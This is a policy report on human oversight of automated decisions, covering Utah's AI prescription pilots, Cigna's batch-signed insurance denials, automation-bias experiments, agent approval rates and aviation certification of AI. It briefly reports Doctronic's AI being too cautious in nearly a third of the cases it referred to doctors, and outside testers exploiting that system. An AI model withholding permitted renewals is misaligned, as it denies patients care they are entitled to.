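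The JAMA Health Forum commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards. Doctronic's main defence is that patients are also harmed when they go without their drugs. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to people not taking prescribed medicine, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription. Faster renewals could plausibly save some of those lives. About three months into the pilot, however, the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, as it acknowledged in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

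### What the first five months showed

Before the launch, Doctronic's evidence was a study by its own scientists of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases. Diagnosis is a different task from renewing a prescription, and Bressman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have asked for data on refills first.

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed 91% of the time. When the first doctor instead asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. The first or second doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI passed the remaining 28% of requests to doctors, who considered the AI too cautious in nearly a third of them.

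These figures are encouraging for a system with a doctor checking its decisions, but less reassuring for one without. The test was generous, since a renewal counted as sound if either of two doctors would accept it, and 3% still failed, or seven or eight in every 250. In the second phase, the AI would send such renewals to the pharmacy before a doctor saw them. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. By the spring, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. Outside testers had found ways to exploit the system deliberately, but the state thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

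Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would spare doctors some needless work, but it would also make the five-month figures a poor guide to the version patients would then be using.

### Who pays

The contract preserved an injured patient's right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service limited it. According to the state's May memorandum, the company asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 a renewal, the cap would have been $200 for almost everyone.

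The state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. It now says contracts bar companies in the sandbox from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Before enrolling a patient, companies must either hold malpractice insurance that explicitly covers decisions started by AI or insure themselves. Self-insurance protects patients less, because it works only if the company still has money when the claim arrives. According to Nau, Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its doctors are liable for problems the AI causes.

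### Nolla and the 501st patient

Doctronic's AI continues a treatment that a human chose, but in October 2026 Utah authorised software to choose one. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the company Nolla Health may use AI to write first prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month. Adult patients answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. It can prescribe only topical treatments such as creams, and must turn away or refer people who have severe acne or are pregnant or breastfeeding.

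Nolla's use of a face scan makes it even harder for Nolla than for Doctronic to argue that its software falls outside device regulation. Software that analyses a medical image fails the first of the FDA's four criteria, no matter who reviews the result, and a scan taken to diagnose a skin disease is probably a medical image.

Doctors withdraw from Nolla's prescriptions in three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026):

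| Doctors' part | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: first prescriptions for acne |
|---|---|---|
| Approve before issue | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 100 patients, with two doctors for each prescription |
| Review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Review a sample | 5–10% a month | 10% a month, plus every referral to a doctor and every side effect |

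To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with its doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Doctronic's 91% agreement with first reviewers would not have met the 95% target. Nolla's first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, so the third stage cannot start before 28 December 2026, even if the pilot began on 5 October, the day it was announced.

Suppose it does start, and the 501st patient is pregnant. The app fails to establish this and prescribes a cream she should not use. There is a one in ten chance that a doctor will ever read her prescription, unless she reports a side effect or the app refers her case. It will still carry a doctor's name. If Nolla's contract protects named prescribers as Doctronic's does, the licensing division will not discipline that doctor for lending their name. The patient can sue, and the company or its insurer may have to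 pay. The state can end the pilot, and a severe reaction would require doctors to review every prescription again.

Liability and oversight are therefore fairly well covered, but no clinician will have decided that this patient should have this cream. The first trained professional to look at the order may be the pharmacist who fills it. Pharmacists have their own legal responsibility for the prescriptions they dispense. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, another law firm's note, lists how that responsibility applies to an AI's decision as an open question.

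## Human approval in practice: bulk-signed insurance denials and experiments on review

Utah is gradually removing doctors from prescription approval, but many states require a doctor to make the final decision before a health insurer refuses, on medical grounds, to pay for care. Each such refusal formally has a human in the loop, but records from Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, suggest that the doctor's involvement can be minimal.

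### Cigna's batches

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", uses a list of tests and procedures with the diagnoses that justify each one. When a clinic sends a bill, software compares the codes on it with the list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the software passes the claim to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, who can sign a denial.

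According to ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation with The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February.

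Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his file and judged the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal.

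The savings depended on signing denials quickly. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a nerve test that cost a few hundred dollars. It calculated that adding the test to the list would let it refuse about 17,800 claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives told ProPublica that a denial can cost a few hundred dollars when it goes through the usual review by a nurse and then a doctor. That review would probably have cost more than it saved, and Cigna might well have kept paying for the test.

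Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. In a rebuttal that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple matching software that uses no AI or algorithm and speeds up payment. Cigna says elsewhere that the system covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way, and that a clinic can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. The check happens after treatment, so patients may face a bill but do not go without care.

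All of this limits the harm, but it does not show that the doctor's signature added anything. Cigna's better argument is that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, also rejects claims automatically when the codes don't fit. But ProPublica points out that Medicare's automatic system does not reject claims on medical grounds, whereas Cigna told van Terheyden, in a letter with a doctor's signature, that his test was not "medically necessary".

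### "Pushes the button"

Policyholders sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, since the plaintiffs alleged that doctors were using the system. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

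Drozd was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so he assumed the plaintiffs' account was true. He also dismissed their direct claim for benefits, because they had not identified any plan terms that entitled them to the tests. A denial can therefore breach the insurer's duties if nobody qualified made it, even when it is correct under the plan.

Cigna told the court in a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate, and that its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. The trial may depend on whether that amounts to a medical decision.

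By 24 August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and lawyers were still questioning its witnesses, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, the two sides asked for a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

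### What the new laws ask of the reviewer

California already allowed only licensed professionals to deny care on medical grounds when the Cigna story broke. *California SB 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, adds that software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another professional competent in the clinical issues must decide by reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The act covers reviews after treatment as well as before it, so a doctor who sees only billing codes would probably fail to meet its requirements.

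The statute also requires the insurer to give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial. That professional signs off on a single decision, and the provider can call them for an explanation. State inspectors may examine the software, and the regulator can fine the insurer. But the statute sets no minimum time for a review, and it still allows software to recommend a denial for a person to adopt.

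Arizona used to require the medical director who denied a request for prior authorisation, meaning advance approval of a treatment, to sign the denial, according to a bill summary from the Arizona House of Representatives. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* reports that in September 2025 the state dropped the physical signature but still required an internal record of which director was responsible. Since 1 July 2026 the Arizona Legislature has also required the medical director to review each such denial individually, use "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on recommendations "from any other source", which covers a nurse's draft as well as a program's output. The law now explicitly requires the judgment that people had assumed came with a signature.

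RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven other states that passed such laws in 2026, and Holland & Knight (2026) adds Indiana. The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah will take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's will follow a year later. Washington's legislature passed its version without a dissenting vote, and most of the act took effect on 11 June, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026). PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports that reviewers in Washington must evaluate each patient's clinical history and may not base a denial solely on AI.

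Utah will forbid insurers' reviewers to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The National Law Review reports that insurers will also have to tell the state's insurance department whether they use AI in reviewing requests. Since 1 October, Alabama has required insurers to certify every year that their AI does not rely on group datasets, does not discriminate and undergoes periodic checks for accuracy. This certificate covers a process, unlike a reviewer's signature on one patient's case.

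A ban on relying "solely" on software is weak by itself, because a doctor who glances at a diagnosis code before accepting the software's recommendation has technically relied on both. California's list of what the reviewer must consider is harder to evade, because an inspector can check whether the reviewer opened the patient's record. These state laws generally do not cover health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves, because federal law governs those plans.

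### How many reviewers it takes

The number of reviewers a company needs is the number of decisions a day, times the minutes each review takes, divided by the minutes a reviewer can work a day. This calculation assumes that a reviewer can concentrate on cases for six hours a day. Cigna's 300,000 denials over about 40 working days come to 7,500 a day.

| Decisions a day | Reviewers at 1 minute each | At 4 minutes | At 15 minutes |
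|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 12 | 42 |
| 7,500 (Cigna's denials) | 21 | 84 | 313 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,778 | 11,112 | 41,667 |

At the reported 1.2 seconds each, one doctor could get through a day's PxDx denials in two and a half hours. According to Cigna's own records, a prior authorisation took four minutes in early 2022. At that pace, the PxDx denials alone would have occupied 84 doctors, but Cigna circulated its monthly performance figures to only a little over 70.

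Four minutes may not be enough to review a case either. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) interviewed Debby Day, who spent more than 15 years as a medical director at Cigna and reviewed cases that nurses had flagged for denial. She found a newborn's request filed under the mother's name, and an ultrasound request that a nurse wanted to refuse because the file gave the wrong body part. Catching such mistakes slowed her down, and in October 2020 Cigna put her on a plan to raise her productivity score and warned that she could lose her job.

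Day saw the four minutes as a limit. Cigna told Rucker and Armstrong that four minutes was an average, that doctors may not "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation, and that Day was a disgruntled former employee. Both agree that Cigna counted cases. Day said that when she and others asked how often appeals overturned their decisions, nobody would tell them. Measuring reviewers' speed without telling them their error rate gives them a strong reason to hurry.

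Doctors at other insurers also have heavy caseloads. ProPublica cites testimony in a case involving Aetna that one medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year. At six hours a day and 240 days a year, that leaves just under nine minutes per case, which may be enough for a vitamin D test but is little time to review a disputed cancer treatment.

### Reviewers who have time

More time would not fully solve the problem, because people tend to follow the machine even when they study a case properly. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

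When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly in 20% of cases, the moderately experienced in 25% and even the most experienced in only 46%. No patient depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have taken less care than they do at work. But nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, whereas someone reviewing good software sees errors far less often and has less reason to stay alert.

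Language models produce the same effect with arguments instead of grades. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment on 44 doctors in Pakistan, randomly divided into two groups. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice as well as ordinary references. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the other. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

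The trial was small, and it used written cases, which are easier to put aside than patients. The result is still worrying because all the doctors had 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output. They could also independently review the basis for a recommendation, as the FDA's fourth criterion requires.

AI agents ask people for approval many times an hour. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asks for permission before steps such as running a command or changing a file. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests. The rate doesn't show whether users catch harmful requests. If 1,000 requests include ten harmful ones, a user who approves 930 may have stopped all ten or none of them. A high approval rate shows only that most prompts don't change what the agent does, and people who learn this tend to stop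 reading them.

Many users stop approving each action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work, which may be a better use of their attention. Watching is better suited to code that a programmer can restore from a backup than to a bank transfer that nobody can reverse.

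### Does a duty of human review make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that by assuming people can, the policies let agencies feel justified in adopting flawed systems. The human reviewer makes the system look safe and takes the blame when it fails, while the officials and companies who chose it escape scrutiny.

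Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine that case before the agency went ahead.

Cigna's program fits the argument, because the doctors' signatures made its legality arguable. Without them, refusing 300,000 claims on medical grounds would have plainly broken many states' rules. A former official who helped devise the program told ProPublica that executives thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone" and that the company's lawyers approved it.

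Defenders of human review can reply that these failures come from badly designed review, and that people do better when they review fewer cases, are trained for the task and form an opinion before seeing the software's recommendation. The evidence for these three conditions is uneven.

Selecting cases for closer review has the best support. Lång and colleagues (2023) reported a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women in which software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read the riskiest images and one read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image. Radiologists using the software found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the other group, and did 44% fewer readings. The trial shows that giving riskier cases more attention can work better than giving every case the same attention, but it did not measure how often radiologists corrected the software's mistakes.

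Some evidence also supports changing when reviewers see the software's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested 199 people on decisions about nutrition. Designs that made people think first, for instance by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, reduced reliance on bad advice more than explanations did. Participants liked those designs least, so staff who are given a choice probably won't choose them. The case for training is the weakest, given how the doctors in Pakistan performed after 20 hours of it.

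Whoever selects the cases for review can also influence the outcomes. ProPublica reported that EviCore, a company that insurers hire to decide on requests for treatment, can adjust its algorithm to raise or lower the chance that a doctor screens a request. Staff called this "the dial". A doctor may deny a request that would otherwise have been approved automatically, so sending more requests to doctors makes denials more likely. This selective review saves the insurer money. An insurer that wanted to catch wrongful denials would instead review the denials most likely to be overturned on appeal.

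On this evidence, Green is right about the usual rule, which requires a person to approve and leaves everything else to the company. Such a rule identifies somebody to blame and catches an unknown share of the errors. But his objection doesn't justify letting software refuse care alone. A duty to read the file before refusing makes refusals more expensive for the insurer, which protects patients even if the doctor is no better than the program at spotting mistakes. The 1.2-second figure came from documents that Cigna never meant to publish, so whether the new laws protect patients in this way depends on whether regulators ask for the records that would reveal a breach: how long each review took, whether the reviewer opened the file, and how often the reviewer disagreed with the software.

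## Aircraft: certifying the software in advance and leaving the pilot in command

Much of the software on an aircraft acts too fast for anyone to approve each action. A flight control computer may move the control surfaces many times a second, so the aircraft could not fly if someone had to review each movement, as the rules for insurance denials require for each denial. Aviation authorities instead require people to examine the design before the aircraft flies, and they make one person responsible for the flight.

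### From the design office to the cockpit

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A company with a new design must show that the design meets the airworthiness standards and sign a statement certifying that it has complied. If the FAA agrees and finds no unsafe feature, it issues a type certificate for the design. Software comes under these rules because it is part of the aircraft, so nobody has to decide whether it is complex enough to be a model or whether a professional could check its reasoning.

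The type certificate is an early link in a chain of approvals:

| Who answers | For what | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The design meets the standards | Every aircraft of the type |
| FAA | The type certificate | Every aircraft of the type |
| FAA or its delegate | The aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly | One aircraft |
| Mechanic | The maintenance work is sound | One job |
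| Captain and dispatcher | The flight can be made safely | One airline flight |
| Pilot in command | The operation of the aircraft | Everything that happens in flight |

The mechanic's signature in the logbook approves the aircraft's return to service, but only for the work performed. European rules call this a certificate of release to service. A mechanic who replaces a faulty sensor vouches for the replacement, not for the software that reads the sensor. Software may diagnose the fault, but it can't sign because it can't hold a mechanic's certificate.

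At most US airlines, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground both sign a release before each flight, and may do so only if both believe the flight can be made safely. Once the flight is under way, federal regulation 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as necessary. By taking command, the pilot accepts responsibility for the flight without signing for each action of the autopilot.

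The FAA has too few engineers to check every drawing and test, so federal law lets it delegate some of that work. Individual engineers, called designated engineering representatives, can sign forms on the FAA's behalf stating that particular data meet the standards. Under rules from 2005, the FAA can also delegate to a unit inside a company, called an Organization Designation Authorization. The manufacturer pays the unit's members, who make findings for the government. To get examiners who knew the aircraft well, the FAA accepted much less separation between checkers and builders than US bank regulators once expected at banks.

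### How much checking a program needs

Before anyone writes the software, engineers ask what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed or acted when it shouldn't. They rank the results, called failure conditions, by severity, and more severe conditions have to be rarer. The ranks run from no effect on safety to catastrophic, which usually means losing the aircraft and most of the people in it.

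The ranking also determines how carefully the maker must develop the software. DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011, sets five levels, and the FAA and its European counterpart accept it as a way to show compliance. The table gives the usual match for large airliners:

| Worst failure condition | Target per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
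|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Under 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | Under 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | Under 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | Under 1 in 1,000, for reference | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | None | E | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities apply to the failure condition as a whole, and DO-178C doesn't claim that level A software fails once in a billion hours. Nobody could show that by testing, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to log a billion hours. Software also fails because of design errors rather than wear, so it fails the same way every time it encounters a situation that its designers got wrong.

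The standard therefore requires evidence of how engineers built the software. They derive software requirements from the system requirements, refine these into more detailed ones, and write the code from those. They must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement, because code without one might do something nobody asked for.

Testers then check that their requirement-based tests have exercised the code. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make each decision in the code come out both true and false. At level A, they must show that every condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program deploys the spoilers only when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is idle, level A requires at least three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one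 of them true.

When the maker changes the software, it must work out what the change could affect, repeat the relevant checks, and get the changed design approved by the FAA or a delegate. If a defect appears in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which forbids anyone to fly the aircraft without the fix.

### The 737 MAX: correct code, wrong assumption

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted without a command from the pilots and relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. If the pilots corrected the movement but the sensor still showed a high nose, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

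On 29 October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and 189 people died. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

DO-178C is good at catching code that departs from its requirements, but MCAS did what Boeing had specified, and the requirements themselves were unsafe. In its safety assessment, Boeing had rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic, which made it easier to justify relying on a single sensor. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and follow an existing procedure for a runaway tail. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator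 without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. In its final report (2020), the House transportation committee said that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in an earlier simulator session and had called the result catastrophic, and that Boeing didn't tell the FAA.

Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The pilots had final authority over the aircraft, and the safety case depended on their stopping MCAS if it malfunctioned, but most of them had never heard of it.

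Over the course of the project, the FAA delegated most of the detailed certification work to Boeing's own unit, which made it harder for the FAA to notice changes to MCAS. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and several of the FAA engineers responsible for the aircraft didn't know about it. The approval process had a rule for changes, but it worked only if somebody told the right examiner how important the change was.

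The consequences fell mainly on companies. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA kept it on the ground until 18 November 2020. Boeing rewrote MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once for each event, and never overpowers the pilots' control column. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the FAA. A jury acquitted its former chief technical pilot in 2022. The FAA also revoked the certificate of a Florida repair shop that had worked on the Lion Air sensor. A named person had signed at each step, but many people contributed over several years to the most important decision, which was to rate the failure as major.

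### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. It kept delegation but made it stricter. The FAA must now approve each person in a manufacturer's unit who makes findings on the agency's behalf, and a manager who pressures them can face a civil penalty. For airliners, the FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave.

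The act also requires makers of airliners to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. This includes how any system works and can fail if, without a command from the crew, it controls the aircraft or changes its path or speed. That description is close to a legal definition of a software-initiated decision. Banks and hospitals have no general duty to tell their regulators about every program that acts without a person's command.

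The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. It began loosening this control in September 2025, when it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some aircraft of both types, with the FAA and the company alternating weeks.

### An aircraft that lands itself

Autoland, from the avionics company Garmin, takes over when the pilot can't fly the aircraft, whereas MCAS was supposed to help pilots who were flying it. The FAA first certified Autoland in May 2020, on the Piper M600, a small turboprop, and has since approved it on other light aircraft.

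A passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button, and it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. The software chooses a nearby runway based on weather, terrain, fuel and runway length. It announces the emergency by radio, flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can take back control by disconnecting the autopilot.

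Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine King Air 200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland took over automatically and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. It broadcast a synthetic voice message to controllers that the pilot was incapacitated, and early news reports repeated this. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and could still fly. They left the system on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed. The operator described this as an exercise of the pilots' emergency authority under 91.3.

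So even in that case the pilots were on the loop. Software had started the diversion and chosen the runway, but two qualified pilots were watching and could have stopped it. If they had passed out, the regulation would still have named one of them as the final authority, though nobody aboard could have used it. The only people who had accepted responsibility for the landing would have been those who signed for the design years earlier.

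This is easier to accept for Autoland than for most software, because the alternative is usually a crash. A system meant to take over only when the pilot is unconscious would prevent most of those crashes even if it landed safely only nine times in ten. Software that flies an aircraft with a healthy crew would need a far better record to be certified. The greater danger with Autoland is that it could take over when nothing is wrong, so it matters a great deal that the pilot can switch it off.

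### Why machine learning doesn't fit the chain

Engineers can trace Autoland's behaviour to requirements because it is conventional software, but they can't do this with a neural network that recognises runways in camera images. Its developers write a requirement such as "find the runway", then train the network on many thousands of pictures, which adjusts millions of numbers inside it. None of those numbers corresponds to a requirement about fog, or about a road that looks like a runway. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft for the EU, wrote in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026 that the behaviour of such systems may be difficult to describe fully through the "flow-down of requirements" used in conventional development (EASA, 2026).

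Code coverage tests also lose most of their value. A neural network's program mostly multiplies and adds, with few branches, so it can run nearly every statement while processing a single picture. The network could therefore meet DO-178C's coverage requirements and still misclassify a motorway as a runway.

EASA proposes to assess how the system was trained instead. Under what it calls learning assurance, the developer has to show that the data were correct, complete and representative, and that the network works on examples that weren't in its training data. The developer also has to declare the conditions the system is built for, known as its operational design domain. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog summary of the opening chapters of EASA's latest guidance, reports that EASA treats this declaration as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can check whether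 the system was operating within its declared limits even when they can't tell which rule produced an output.

The declaration helps only if tests cover everything inside those limits. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that no safety gaps remain, and suggests dividing the range of conditions into small boxes and checking each one. The number of boxes grows very quickly as conditions are added. If the developer divides ten conditions, such as visibility, sun angle and runway slope, into ten ranges each, there are ten billion boxes to check. According to the blog, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of such a system and aims to bound and manage the uncertainty.

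An engineer who signs for conventional level A software vouches that each piece of code has a known purpose. With a neural network, the engineer instead vouches that the data were good and the tests were broad, and accepts that some behaviour remains unknown.

### EASA's four levels

EASA ranks AI by how much of the deciding it does. The main levels come from its 2023 roadmap, and the blog gives the sub-levels in the 2026 guidance:

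| Level | What the AI does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Decides, without dealing with the AI directly |
| 1A | Adds to what a person perceives | Decides |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Decides |
| 2A | Acts automatically towards the person's goal | Can override at any time |
| 2B | Works with the person towards a shared goal | Can override at any time |
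| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Watches from a distance and steps in when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | None |

A cockpit program that compares diversion airports and explains the options would be level 1B. Software starts to act at level 2, where EASA (2024) describes systems as taking decisions automatically under human oversight. Inside Unmanned Systems covers one example from that round of guidance, an experiment by Boeing and EASA with software that taxis an aircraft while the crew can override or disconnect it.

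The levels apply only to AI. When the pilot is unconscious, autoland has about as much authority as a level 3B system, but it went through ordinary certification because people wrote its rules. This is defensible because written rules are easier to examine than learned ones. But the MAX shows that even a short, fully traceable program can be deadly if it has the wrong authority, so regulators shouldn't assume they can safely leave conventional software out of future schemes.

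### The rules so far

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for public comment on 10 November 2025. The draft responds to the EU's AI Act, which leaves most of its requirements for high-risk aviation systems to be built into aviation law. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the draft covers levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from a fixed body of labelled or unlabelled data. EASA left generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, for later.

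In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for aviation trainers, EASA explains that the draft would initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be and wouldn't let a safety-related system go on learning in service. Developers would retrain it offline and introduce each new version through a documented change process. This avoids the self-recalibrating models that worry British bank regulators. It also means an airline can't accept a supplier's overnight update to a language model the way a bank might.

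Pilots want stricter limits. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that might give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Taken literally, this would rule out level 2 for the flight deck. Pilots have jobs to protect, but they also have good reason to ask which errors they will be expected to catch. EASA partly agrees and accepts in its September paper that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough.

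EASA is behind its own schedule. Its second proposal will fit the general framework into the rules for airworthiness, flight operations, pilot licensing and other fields, according to the project's formal terms, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled consultation on this proposal for the first quarter of 2026 and the resulting rules for 2027. But on 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the second proposal was still to come. Comments on the first had closed in March, and EASA hadn't yet answered them. The plan schedules the rules for other fields, such as airports, for 2028 and lists a separate project on "smart cockpits" as on hold.

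Until the rules arrive, EASA can approve AI one product at a time. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) notes that the agency was already applying its guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product with features that existing standards didn't foresee. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois says the first candidates are likely to be systems that warn of a runway overrun and systems that detect other traffic. Both fit aviation's existing division of responsibility, because a warning leaves the action to the pilot.

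Higher levels may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at level 3B until 2050, but the agency has started work on the guidance.

### When no human is there

In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper (EASA, 2026) for ten weeks of comment, ending on 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, systems that reason from stored knowledge, and level 3. EASA writes that level 3 applications open the way to operations in which the human end user may be "remotely present, or not present". A concept paper isn't law, and EASA describes this one as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*.

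The blog describes two alternatives to having a pilot monitor the system throughout. With remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, a separate "operational oversight system" monitors it instead of a human. EASA intends both to meet the AI Act's requirement that people be able to oversee high-risk AI effectively.

Remote oversight plausibly satisfies the act, although the person depends on the system to detect its own faults. An MCAS with a faulty sensor would not have raised an alert about itself. Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with the act. A second program can make a system safer, just as a second sensor would have made the MAX safer, but it can't explain itself to an authority or lose a licence. If it failed to stop the first program, investigators would have to turn to the people who designed and approved both.

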